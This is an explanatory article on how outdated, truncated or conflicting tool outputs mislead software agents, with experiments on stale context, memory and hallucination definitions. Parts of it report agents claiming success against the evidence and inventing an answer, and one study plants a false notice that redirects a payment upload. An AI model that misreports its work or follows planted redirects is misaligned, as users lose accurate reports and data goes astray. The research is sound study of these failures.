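# How stale, partial and conflicting observations mislead language-model agents in software environments

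## What does an agent know about its software environment?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands, query databases and open web pages. People use such agents to fix bugs, release new versions of a service or book flights. The model can observe the software it works on only through the text that its tools return. That text may be out of date, lack a line the agent needs, or contradict something the agent read earlier, and still look ordinary. An agent can therefore interpret this text correctly and still take the wrong action. Most of the experiments on such errors date from 2026.

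### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as a synonym. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model follows, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the program around it, so testing an agent tests both together.

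The loop itself is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other products work in much the same way:

1. The harness puts together the context, which is all the text the model receives: instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file.
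3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the request and the tool's output to the context and calls the model again.

The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. In the Copilot SDK, according to GitHub's documentation, each pass is one call to the model. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, describes a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first runs the test suite, which shows three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. Once all three pass, it writes a closing message. By then, the model's only information about the first test run is the text that the harness has carried forward.

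### Observations are snapshots

An observation is what a tool returns to the agent at one moment, such as a file's text, a command's output or a web page. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, stress that observations are snapshots rather than live views. A developer, another agent or a database transaction can change the source a second later, but the copy in the agent's context does not change.

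That copy includes little besides its content. In Bolin's example, the record of a tool result has three fields: a type, an identifier that links the result to its call, and the output, which here is the text of a README file. No field records when the file was read or how far to trust the source. Some outputs contain their own dates, as log lines usually do, but this depends on the tool. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) inspected the source code of four open harnesses: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode. All four have enforceable controls on what the agent may execute, such as approval prompts for shell commands, but none keeps a general record of how fresh its observations are. OpenClaw's instructions do advise the model to check changeable facts live.

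Leaving old observations in place also saves money. A provider can reuse computation from the previous call only for the part of the prompt that is identical from the start, so Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one. Bolin explains that when the working directory or permissions change mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the earlier one unchanged. Updating an outdated file near the top of the context would require recomputing everything after it. When a user resumes a session, Anthropic's SDK restores the full context, including the files the agent had read, so a session paused on Friday and resumed on Monday starts with Friday's versions of those files.

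Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether adding the time to each message helps agents judge when a tool result is out of date. They built 1,864 conversations in which a user's last question could be answered from an earlier tool result, varied the time that had passed before that question, and asked people whether the agent should call the tool again or answer without doing so. They then compared 18 models with the human verdicts, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, even where people thought the old result was good enough. The 18 included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence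 about current systems. But they show that a model can have an observation's age in its context and use it poorly.

### State, observation and history

Let $s_t$ be the true state of the environment at step $t$, which covers every file, database, running process and remote service. Anthropic's guide to evaluations illustrates the difference between this state and the text of a session with the example of a booking agent. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

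A tool call gives the agent an observation of that state,

$$o_t = O(s_t),$$

where $O$ stands for the channel through which the agent looks, say a file read or a web request. A different tool call means a different $O$. Writing $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, the history before that step is

$$h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and the agent picks its next action from the task $q$ and this history:

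$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, h_t).$$

The policy, $\pi$, covers both the model and the harness, and the tilde means that the choice can involve chance. *HyperTool* (2026) writes the loop in nearly this form. Sheng and colleagues refine it by splitting each observation into its content and the channel it came through, so that a claim in an approval record and the same claim in a downloaded note count as different evidence.

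The true state does not appear in the last formula. Suppose two environments have produced the same history up to step 9, but in one of them a colleague edited a file at step 6. The agent will choose its next action the same way in both. If the two situations call for different actions, the agent cannot get both right by reasoning about $h_9$, however carefully, and needs another observation to tell them apart.

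Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *ProgAgent* (2026) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Åström and counts databases, workspace files and tools as parts of the environment's state. The agent's tool calls can also change that state, so an agent that edits a file can make its earlier reading of the file out of date.

### Why the agent never sees the whole state

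An agent cannot observe some of its environment's state. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) states that in its test environments the agent receives no information beyond the tool descriptions and the observations that come back, and this holds generally. If no tool reaches a service, or the agent lacks permission to open a folder, nothing about either will enter the history unless another source mentions it.

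A model can also take in only a limited amount of text per call, and harnesses ration it. According to Anthropic's tools reference page for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output by default. When a successful command produces too much text to include directly, the model gets a preview and the path to a file containing the rest. An agent that hands part of a job to a subagent, which has its own context, gets only the subagent's final result, not the tool outputs behind it. Agents can also narrow their own view. In the method that *ProgAgent* studies, the model writes a short program that calls several tools and prints only selected results.

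An agent reads its environment over several steps, so the first file may have changed by the time it opens the last. Even an agent that read everything would have seen each part at a different moment, and the versions it saw might never have existed together.

An agent can also lose access to what it has already seen. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), the agent works from a processed version of its history, $m_t = f(h_t)$, where $f$ may truncate the history, summarise it or retrieve parts of it from a memory. When the context nears its limit, Codex and Claude Code both replace older material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in this step. Details such as a number in an early log can presumably be lost too.

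### One deployment task, three misleading observations

Suppose a company asks an agent to deploy a new release of its orders service to production and to remove the old version once the new one works.

At step 3, an agent reads a configuration file that names the database `orders-db-1`. At step 6, a colleague finishes moving the data to `orders-db-2` and updates the file. At step 9, the agent writes the deployment command with the old name, and the new release starts saving customers' orders in the abandoned database. The agent's observation was accurate at step 3 but stale by step 9, meaning that it no longer matched its source because of its age. Reading the file again immediately before the deployment would have shown the new name. An observation can also be stale on arrival, if the tool returns an old cached copy.

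Liu and colleagues produced a real case very similar to this one. Their agent managed a small web shop and read a configuration file that set free shipping at orders of 100 or more. They lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When they asked whether an order of 60 would ship free, the agent said no.

Some harnesses guard against some stale observations. Claude Code's edit tool replaces a passage only if the old text the model supplies exactly matches the file's current content. If the file has changed elsewhere since the model read it, the result includes a note about the change. But the tool compares only the text of an edit, so it doesn't catch an outdated database name in a deployment command.

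*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale" in a second sense, for any observation older than a fixed number of turns, whose text the harness then replaces with a placeholder. Such an observation may still be true, and what the agent read in the configuration file above could have gone out of date within a single turn.

Now suppose that the configuration never changed. Before the release can run, a separate job has to add a column to the orders table, and the agent opens that job's log to check that it worked. The log has 900 lines. The tool returns the first 200, which record only completed steps, but line 871 records that the job failed and undid its changes. The agent deploys, the new release looks for a column that does not exist, and every order fails. What the agent read was true and current, but it was partial, meaning that it left out something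 the decision depended on. Every observation leaves out most of the world, so whether one counts as partial depends on the decision. The same 200 lines would have been enough for an agent that only needed to know when the job started. Reading the end of the log would have prevented the mistake, but querying the table for the new column would have been better because that check does not rely on the log.

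It helps if the tool marks output it has shortened. When Claude Code shortens a file, it attaches a notice that the view is partial. It also requires a model to read a file before editing it, and a shortened read does not count. Newer Claude models are exempt from this requirement in many cases. In the deployment, 200 lines without such a notice look the same as a short log of a successful job.

In the last variant, the column exists and the new release is running. The company's status page lists the release as healthy, but the agent gets an error when it runs a health check, a request sent straight to the release. These are conflicting observations because they cannot both be true of the release as it is now. The agent trusts the status page and removes the old version, which leaves customers with no working service. It should have checked when the page was last updated, repeated the health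 check, and kept the old version for as long as the check failed. The health check deserves more weight because it tests the release directly, but one failure is not conclusive, since a service that is still starting up can fail one check and pass the next.

In each variant the agent could have taken another look and did not, a failure that Sheng and colleagues call an evidence-grounding defect.

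Real cases often mix these kinds of evidence. If the status page refreshes every ten minutes, its "healthy" may describe the service before the new release, in which case the conflict is between a stale observation and a fresh one. *STALE* (2026) reports this pattern in LightMem, a system that stores memories for agents. In one test, the stored memories linked a user first to Seattle and later to Austin. The system was then asked about neighbourhood resources in a question that still presupposed Seattle. It ranked the old Seattle memory first and no Austin memory higher than tenth, and its answer opened with advice about Seattle. The system had stored the new information but had no reliable step for deciding which memory should govern the answer.

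Partial evidence can hide a conflict. If the agent in the deployment example had opened only the status page, it would have seen one reassuring result and no sign of trouble. If compaction had kept both results but dropped their times and order, the agent would have had "healthy" and "error" with no way to tell which came later.

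## How does acting on misleading evidence differ from hallucination and misperception?

An agent that deploys a release against the wrong database may have made up the name, misread the configuration file, or correctly copied the name from a file that was out of date. The command looks the same in all three cases, and people tend to say that the agent hallucinated. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the agent's belief with what its tools returned, and what the tools returned with the true state.

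### Four questions about an error

Four questions sort most errors of this kind:

1. Did the agent read the output correctly?
2. Does its belief rest on something in its context?
3. Was the output true, complete and current?
4. Could the agent have found out with its tools?

An agent that reads an output wrongly has misperceived it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) calls this "perception hallucination" when the agent planned and called its tools correctly but then misinterpreted, left out or distorted what the tools returned.

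An agent hallucinates, in the narrow sense, when it invents a belief that nothing in its context supports. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asked a colleague for permission to delete several code repositories. The colleague replied with a question that the agent had no information to answer, and the agent told her "1-2 weeks". An invented value can be correct by luck, but *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) still counts it as a hallucination if the agent passes it to a tool and the user never provided it.

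In the remaining cases, the agent read the output correctly, relied on it, and was misled. The table shows how the questions apply to the orders service from the deployment example.

| What happened | Read correctly? | Rests on an output? | Output true, complete and current? | Check available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file gives `orders-db-2`, and the agent takes it for `orders-db-1` | No | Yes, misread | Yes | Yes |
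| The agent never opens the file and uses `orders-db-main` because it sounds likely | Nothing to read | No | No output | Yes |
| The agent copies `orders-db-1` from the file, which a colleague then updates | Yes | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| The data has moved, the file still gives `orders-db-1`, and the agent has no other source | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some errors are harder to assign to one row. Suppose the agent lists a folder of 340 files to see whether a rollback script exists. The tool returns only the first 100 names, `rollback.sql` is not among them, and the agent writes a new script over the existing one. The agent inferred from the missing name that the script did not exist, which is a sound inference only if the list is complete. If the tool marked the list as shortened and the agent ignored the notice, the agent misread the output. If there was no notice, the agent had no sign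 that anything was missing, and a partial observation misled it. In either case, it could have looked up the file by name.

Agents also assume that an earlier step succeeded. In another case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but it got the click command wrong and the page did not change. The agent carried on as though it had and sent Mark's password to Mike. Its context still showed the chat with Mike, so it disregarded a true observation. If the tool had instead reported "chat opened" without opening anything, the agent would have relied on a false observation. That would be a silent failure, a tool call that does not do what the agent asked but returns no error. If the tool had returned nothing, the agent would have assumed success without any observation to support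 it.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, has separate labels for making up state that does not exist, forgetting state that does, and claiming success against the evidence. An evaluator needs the full record of tool calls and outputs to tell these apart, because the agent's closing message, such as "The file was created", can be the same in all three cases.

### Evidence-grounding defects

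Sheng and colleagues' definition of an evidence-grounding defect covers the third row of the table but not the fourth. An agent has this defect when it observes a claim about its environment, treats the claim as enough reason to act without using available, current evidence to settle whether it is true, and does the task wrongly as a result.

In their example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to the address `/pay/upload`. The agent finds a notice that `/payV2/upload` has replaced this address. The notice is false, but the agent uploads the report to the second address and tells the user why. The agent read the notice correctly and invented nothing. An attacker planted this notice, but the definition also covers a notice that was true when written and has since gone out of date.

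The definition requires an available check because some errors are beyond any agent's power to avoid. Suppose an agent has learned everything its tools can tell it, and on that evidence the claim is true with probability $p$. If the agent must act, and the right action depends on whether the claim is true, then even the best possible policy goes wrong with probability

$$\min(p,\, 1-p).$$

Only a new observation can lower this figure, and one that shows whether the claim is true lowers it to zero. An agent that could have obtained such an observation but acted without it made an avoidable error.

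Sheng and colleagues therefore give every test case a correct path, a false path and a way to check. They also expect the agent to succeed without the misleading claim, so that a failure doesn't just mean the task was too hard. Before counting a defect, they examine both the outcome and the record of the run to see whether the misleading claim led the agent to that outcome.

Under this definition, whether an error counts as a defect depends on the harness as well as the model, because both affect which checks are available. If an administrator removes the agent's permission to query the list of current addresses, the same behaviour may stop being a defect and become an unavoidable error. An agent that skips an available check but happens to be right also has no defect, although its habits are no better. The definition also doesn't limit how much time or other resources a check may take. Rereading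 a file takes a moment, but restoring a backup to test it can take hours. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when the time and resources it takes are worth less than $(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true and $L$ is the loss from acting on it if it is false.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how much a later chance to see true evidence can matter. They gave the same agent the same instructions and search tool, and changed only what the tool returned. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 44.8 with faithful results and 22.3 with none. It scored 4.7 when every search returned passages from the wrong pages, and 39.1 when the first result was misleading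 but later searches could return faithful ones.

The agent could not have found the answer by searching, because every search returned wrong passages. But it could have ignored them and answered from its own knowledge, as it did when the tool returned nothing, so much of the loss was avoidable even without a check. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, scoring 65.8 with faithful results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 with wrong results. Both models are old. The wrong passages were mostly irrelevant rather than false, which should have made them easier to reject.

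### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that believes what an outdated file says is hallucinating, partly because the word has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for statements that the source document did not support, even true ones. As chatbots spread, it came to mean fluent but false statements. A summary that faithfully repeats an error in its source is a hallucination in this last sense but not in the summarisation sense.

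Their proposal is to state the standard each time. An evaluator specifies a reference world $W$, which fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. An output $y$ to an input $x$ is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}.$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output, and $T_{W,P}$ marks each one as true, false or unknown. In the web shop example, the free-shipping threshold changed from 100 to 50 after the agent had read it, and the agent answered that an order of 60 does not ship free. That answer is correct if $W$ is the file as the agent read it, but a hallucination if $W$ is the shop as it now is. For agents, Liu, Gangal and colleagues use the environment as the reference. They call only wrong beliefs hallucinations,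 and classify bad actions based on correct beliefs as planning errors.

*MIRAGE-Bench* uses the agent's context as its standard. It defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to at least one of three things:

- the task instructions, as when an agent acts on wishes the user never expressed;
- the history of the session, as when it repeats a step it has completed;
- its observations of the environment, as when it clicks a button that the page does not contain.

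Hallucinated actions are therefore a subset of wrong actions, which can also come from poor planning or ignorance of how a website works. To build the test, the researchers ran agents on existing benchmarks and froze the sessions just before an error was likely, such as when a page did not change as expected, a goal could not be reached or a question fell outside the task. They kept a frozen session only if the context held enough evidence for a correct decision.

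This makes the test easy to repeat, since everything needed to judge an action is in the text that the model received. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the actions and agreed with human annotators on about 76% of a sample of 160. Among the models of 2024 and 2025 that completed the test, hallucination rates ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. But the rule for keeping sessions also excludes those in which an agent faithfully follows a false file, because its context does not hold enough evidence for a correct decision. A model could therefore score perfectly on *MIRAGE-Bench* and still fail every time a file changes without the change appearing in its context.

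Liu, Fang and Qian, who ran the web shop experiment, compare the agent's answer with the current source and use the term "stale-context hallucination". This comparison matches what a user cares about, since the customer receives a wrong answer whatever its cause. But the term suggests that the model made something up, although many of the wrong answers in their tests repeated the outdated text.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the live environment as the standard, and applies it to tool calls. Every call depends on certain conditions, such as a file existing or a Python module containing a particular function. If any of these conditions is false when the agent proposes the call, the paper counts the call as hallucinated tool use. In 4,398 recorded sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, 9,595 of 120,801 calls met this definition. About 43% of those involved wrong files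 or folders, and 42% involved missing modules or names, as when an agent tried to import `env` from a module that offers only `Env`.

A program can test such conditions before the call runs, and one such program takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds without using a language model. But the count combines agents that guessed a path with agents that read it in an old listing, and these two problems need different repairs.

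Broader definitions of hallucination can be inconsistent. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) counts reliance on outdated memories that the agent did not verify as hallucination, along with errors caused by a faulty camera or microphone. Yet it also describes agent hallucinations as arising within the agent's own cognitive processes. Errors caused by a broken camera, or by a configuration file that someone else changed, do not fit that description.

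### An experiment that separates reading from trusting

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) designed an experiment to measure an agent's reading separately from its use of outdated information. Their test, SpatialSTALE, uses the simple game FrozenLake, in which the player crosses an eight-by-eight grid from one corner to the opposite one and dies if it steps into a hole in the ice. The agent starts with 64 true claims in memory, one per cell, such as that the ice at (2,5) is safe. The researchers then turn some safe cells into holes and some holes into safe cells, without updating the agent's memory.

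At every step the agent also receives the whole current grid, as a text list or an image. This view is always correct, so the agent can always check a remembered claim against it. The false claims come from the memory, so the agent can go wrong without inventing anything.

In the first task, the model compares each remembered claim with the current grid and marks the outdated ones. Sun and Zhang score this with F1, which combines the share of marked claims that are outdated with the share of outdated claims that the model marked, and has a maximum of 1. When the grid was given as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all averaged above 0.88, while two small InternVL3 models averaged about 0.22 and 0.31. When the same grids were given as images, scores ranged from 0.067 for GLM-5.1 to 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen did almost as well with images as with text, so the images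 were legible.

GLM's failure combines misperception with misplaced trust. It flagged 4.5% of the "safe" claims about cells that had become holes and 5.0% of those about cells that were still safe, so what the image showed made almost no difference. Claude flagged 92.5% and 1.4%, respectively. In one case, GLM explained that the image clearly showed light blue ice at (2,5), in agreement with the memory, when the cell was a dark hole. It reported 100% confidence in every judgement. The outdated claim seems to have led GLM to misdescribe an accurate image, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong.

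The second task is to cross the grid, and its main results come from GPT-4o with text input. The researchers changed clusters of neighbouring cells and ran 250 games for each way of handling the memory.

| What GPT-4o received besides the current grid | Died | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| All 64 claims, including the outdated ones | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Only the claims that GPT-4o had not marked as outdated | 31.6% | 32.8% |

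GPT-4o ran out of steps in the remaining games. It could read these grids, since its F1 for spotting outdated claims in text was above 0.91 on the same kind of change. But when it wasn't asked to compare the claims with the grid, it walked into holes listed in its context. It died after 8.5 steps on average, while its successful crossings took 14.5. Most of the added deaths disappeared when a separate pass had it compare the claims with the grid and removed the ones it marked as outdated.

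Sun and Zhang then replaced GPT-4o's own marks with perfect ones. The success rate changed by at most two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They note that they could not detect a benefit, but that this does not prove the two equivalent. Many games still ended in death or ran out of steps with the outdated claims gone, and GPT-4o also did poorly without any memory, so it was evidently bad at navigating the grid.

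In a much smaller trial with images, with 30 games per condition, filtering did not consistently help. One would expect this result if a model cannot judge which claims are outdated, but the trial was too small to establish much.

GPT-4o is an old model, and outdated memory harmed newer models less in the same grid game. It raised the death rate from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only from 8.0% to 12.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The game also makes memory look worse than it usually is, because the agent can see the whole grid. It learns nothing new from accurate memories but can die from acting on false ones. Discarding all memory works well in this game but would be a poor rule for a coding agent, because an old note may be the only record of why a setting has its value.

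### What the distinction changes in practice

More recent models show the same gap between reading and judging evidence. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) gave models long records of terminal sessions and asked about their content. GPT-5.5 got only 0.9% of questions wrong when the record directly contained the answer, but 23.1% wrong when the right answer was that the record did not settle the matter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5% and 39.4%. GPT-5.5 almost never made the second kind of mistake on a simple grid world, so the difficulty seems to grow with long and messy records. Despite reading records almost perfectly, GPT-5.5 running in Codex acted on misleading claims in 88.7% of runs in the stress tests of Sheng and colleagues, where every case contained such a claim.

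Reducing fabrication would not prevent this kind of error either. A program that rejected any answer the agent's context didn't support would have blocked the "1-2 weeks" answer to Sarah, but it would have approved the wrong answer about free shipping, because the context did give the threshold as 100. Training a model to stick more closely to its context could even make this kind of error more frequent, though none of these experiments tested that.

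The check that Shan and colleagues built tests calls against the live environment, so it can catch a wrong path whether the agent guessed it or read it in an old file. But it tests only whether a call can run. In the deployment example, the abandoned database still exists, so the command with the old name would pass.

An engineer who finds the wrong database name in a command should therefore look first at what the agent had read. If the agent read a file with the right name but wrote the wrong one, a stronger model or shorter tool output may help. If it never opened the file, the harness can reject names that don't appear in any tool output. If it copied the name correctly but the file had since changed, it needed to read the file again just before deploying. If the file itself was wrong and the agent had nothing else to consult, a better model would have made the same mistake, so the agent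 needs another source or a person to ask.

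## How does an observation go out of date, and what does the agent do then?

An agent can end up with outdated information in two ways. The tool may return an old copy, so the information is already out of date when the model reads it. Or the tool may return the current value, but a user, another agent or another program then changes the source. In the deployment example, the agent would write the same wrong database name in both cases. Reading the file again just before deploying helps only in the second case, because in the first the tool may keep returning the old copy, which says `orders-db-1`.

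### Copies that are old on arrival

Many tools return data from a copy. A search tool may store its results to avoid running the same query twice. Companies often keep a second copy of a busy database for reading, and this copy can lag behind the original by seconds or, under heavy load, minutes. An agent that changes a record and then reads it from the lagging copy may see the old value, conclude that the change failed and repeat it.

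The web has detailed rules for this problem. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Caching*, set out the standard for caches, which store earlier replies from a server so that a browser or another program can reuse them. Each reply has an age, which is the time since the original server generated it or last confirmed it. It also has a freshness lifetime, which the server usually sets. The reply is fresh as long as

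$$\text{age} < \text{freshness lifetime},$$

and stale after that. A server that sets a lifetime of 3,600 seconds allows caches to reuse its reply for an hour without asking again.

If the server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that last changed 40 days ago would then count as fresh for four days. This is a guess that a page that has been stable for a long time will stay stable a little longer. A lifetime set by the server is also generally a guess that the content won't change much before the lifetime ends.

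A fresh reply can therefore be wrong. If a status page has a lifetime of one hour and changes a minute after the cache stores it, the cache can keep serving the old version as fresh for 59 minutes. A cached copy of an airline's baggage policy may be long past its lifetime and still be correct. Under the HTTP standard, the policy is stale and the status page is fresh, but for an agent the status page is the stale one because it no longer matches its source.

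The standard also requires a cache to discard or recheck its copy of a page when a request that changes the page passes through it. Only caches on that request's route do this, so if a colleague updates the page from another network, the agent's cache may keep the old copy.

When a cache reuses a reply without checking it, the cache must add a header giving the reply's age. A tool that extracts only the page's text drops this header, so the age never reaches the model.

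A web cache without a clock must check with the server each time it reuses a stored response. A language model is in a similar position because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, it observes tokens, not elapsed time. An agent that followed the same rule would recheck everything it relied on before each action. A web cache's check can transfer little data, because the server can reply that nothing has changed without resending the content. An agent that rereads a file usually gets the whole text back, and that text takes up space in every later call to the model.

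### How quickly does a copy become unreliable?

The risk depends on the age of the copy and on how often the source changes. As an illustration, suppose a value changes at random moments, on average once every 8 hours, and never changes back. The chance that a copy of age $a$ hours is wrong is

$$P(a) = 1 - e^{-a/8}.$$

For a copy that is 4 hours old, this is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. If a cache keeps copies for up to 4 hours and the agent's request is equally likely to come at any point in that time, the average chance of a wrong answer is

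$$\frac{1}{4}\int_0^4 \left(1 - e^{-a/8}\right) da = 1 - 2\left(1 - e^{-0.5}\right) \approx 21\%.$$

The agent's own delay adds to an observation's age. If the agent receives a 4-hour-old copy and acts on it 2 hours later, the chance of error rises to about 53%. Relying on several values also raises the risk. If an agent uses five such values, each an hour old and changing independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 46%, compared with 12% for a single value.

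Real changes are less regular. A company may move a database once in three years. Configuration files tend to change in bursts around a release, which is also when a deployment agent reads them. The formula also requires the average time between changes, which an agent usually doesn't know.

### Sources that change after the agent reads them

An observation often goes out of date because the agent itself changes what it observed. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that read the file `speech_recognition.py`, edited it, and then tried a second edit based on the text from before the first. The second edit failed because the passage it was meant to replace no longer existed. Agents also often reread files. In one set of tasks, 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads were repeats. It reread some files because they had changed, and others because the earlier text was buried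 in a long context or it wanted to confirm an edit.

Zheng and colleagues changed the harness so that it keeps a list of the files the agent has opened and inserts their current text before each call to the model. They tested this on 573 programming tasks with three Claude Sonnet models (3.7, 4 and 4.5) and Qwen3-Coder-480B. The change reduced the text sent to the models by 9% to 50%, but the share of tasks solved changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Outdated file text seems to have wasted these agents' effort more than it kept them from solving tasks. One likely reason is that an edit based on old text usually fails with an error, which prompts the agent to reread the file.

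A question answered from old text produces no error. Liu, Fang and Qian, who ran the free-shipping experiment described earlier, built a system called Concord for such cases. They define staleness by comparing what the agent has with what it would get by reading again. If $o_i$ is what the agent observed when it read a source $R$ at step $i$, and $C^j$ is its context before a later step $j$, then

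$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \;\text{ and }\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

In the web shop, $o_i$ contained a threshold of 100 and $\text{read}_j(R)$ would have returned 50. Under this definition, an observation that the harness has removed from the context cannot be stale. Any difference in the text makes an observation stale, even a corrected typo. The definition also misses copies that are already out of date when the agent receives them, because a tool that returns the same cached page twice gives $o_i = \text{read}_j(R)$ even if both are wrong.

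Concord works in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, which version and which lines. It also keeps an index from each source to all the results that depend on it.
2. **Invalidation.** When a source changes, Concord looks up the results that depend on it and marks those whose lines overlap with the change.
3. **Reconciliation.** Concord then repairs each marked result. Depending on its settings, it can update the text, add a warning, hide the result from the model or force the agent to read the source again.

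The implementation of Concord that Liu and colleagues tested identifies a file's version by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a change to the file is small, Concord replaces the old text in the agent's context with the new text. A change counts as small if the passage keeps its length and at most a fifth of its words or symbols differ (at most two in a short passage), or if a similarity score is at least 0.78. If the change is larger, Concord hides the old result and tells the agent to read the file again. Changing a threshold from 100 to 50 is a small change by this rule, so the agent would find 50 where it had read 100.

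### A test in which files change back

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA and saved the documents needed to answer them as local files. In each task they altered at least one fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered file into its context, a program restored the original. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored files. The agent could search, list and read files at any time before answering.

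They compared five conditions. In the first, the agent received no help. In the second, the harness added an alert to a tool result saying that the file had been modified. In the third, the agent had a tool that showed the old and new text side by side, and it could not answer until it had seen the latest comparison. The fourth used Concord, and in the fifth the files never changed. The table gives correct answers out of 40, with total tokens, in thousands, in brackets.

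| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 (590) | 15 (409) | 24 (563) |
| Alert | 26 (610) | 23 (431) | 31 (621) |
| Comparison tool | 36 (1,079) | 31 (663) | 38 (903) |
| Concord | 40 (503) | 40 (390) | 40 (525) |
| Files never changed | 40 (285) | 40 (220) | 40 (411) |

Without an alert that a file had changed, many of GLM's wrong answers repeated the altered fact. Alerts helped mainly when the agent then reread the file. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reread a file after an alert, but in only 2 of the 8 in which it saw an alert and didn't reread. In the other 14 tasks, the alert arrived only as the agent was about to answer, and GLM was right in 4. Most of the wrong answers came from runs in which the agent was alerted but did not reread the file. Because the agent chose when to reread, some of the gap in accuracy may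 reflect differences between the tasks.

Agents without help may have reached some of their 15 to 24 correct answers without noticing the change, because the restored files contained real facts from Wikipedia that a model could sometimes have recalled from training. A model couldn't recall the contents of a company's configuration file this way. The token counts may also overstate Concord's advantage, because replacing old text in the middle of the context loses the savings from leaving earlier text unchanged.

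Concord's perfect score also depends on the test. The prototype handles only local files and detects only changes made through one editing tool, `apply_patch`. It would miss a colleague's edit to the shipping threshold in an ordinary text editor. It also doesn't correct anything the agent has derived from the old text. If the agent had written "deploy against `orders-db-1`" in its plan, Concord could correct the earlier copy of the configuration file, but the plan would keep the old name.

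### Why reading again is not always enough

When an agent rereads a file in an ordinary harness, the old text stays in the context alongside the new text, and the model has to use the new one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* by giving models a series of updates to the same variable and asking for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no mistakes on long texts without updates, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

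The current value had not disappeared from the model. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the moment it answered. In cases where Qwen gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. They trace the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text as it writes. If the current value and $k$ old values all match the question equally well, the current one receives only

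$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the attention that goes to these values, so together the old ones can win. Repeating an old value near the question made the problem much worse. In these conditions Qwen gave an old value in 76% to 95% of its answers. An agent that copies a value into its own notes creates such a repetition.

Newer models are better at finding the current value among old ones. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 answers, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. But when models had to read logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both scored 40 out of 40 when they received a snapshot of the final state instead. This task is harder than choosing the later of two readings because the model must work out each state from the ones before it. A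 coding agent is unlikely to fail in this way when it rereads one file, but it might when it reconstructs the state of a system from a day of logs. In that case, it would do better to query the system directly.

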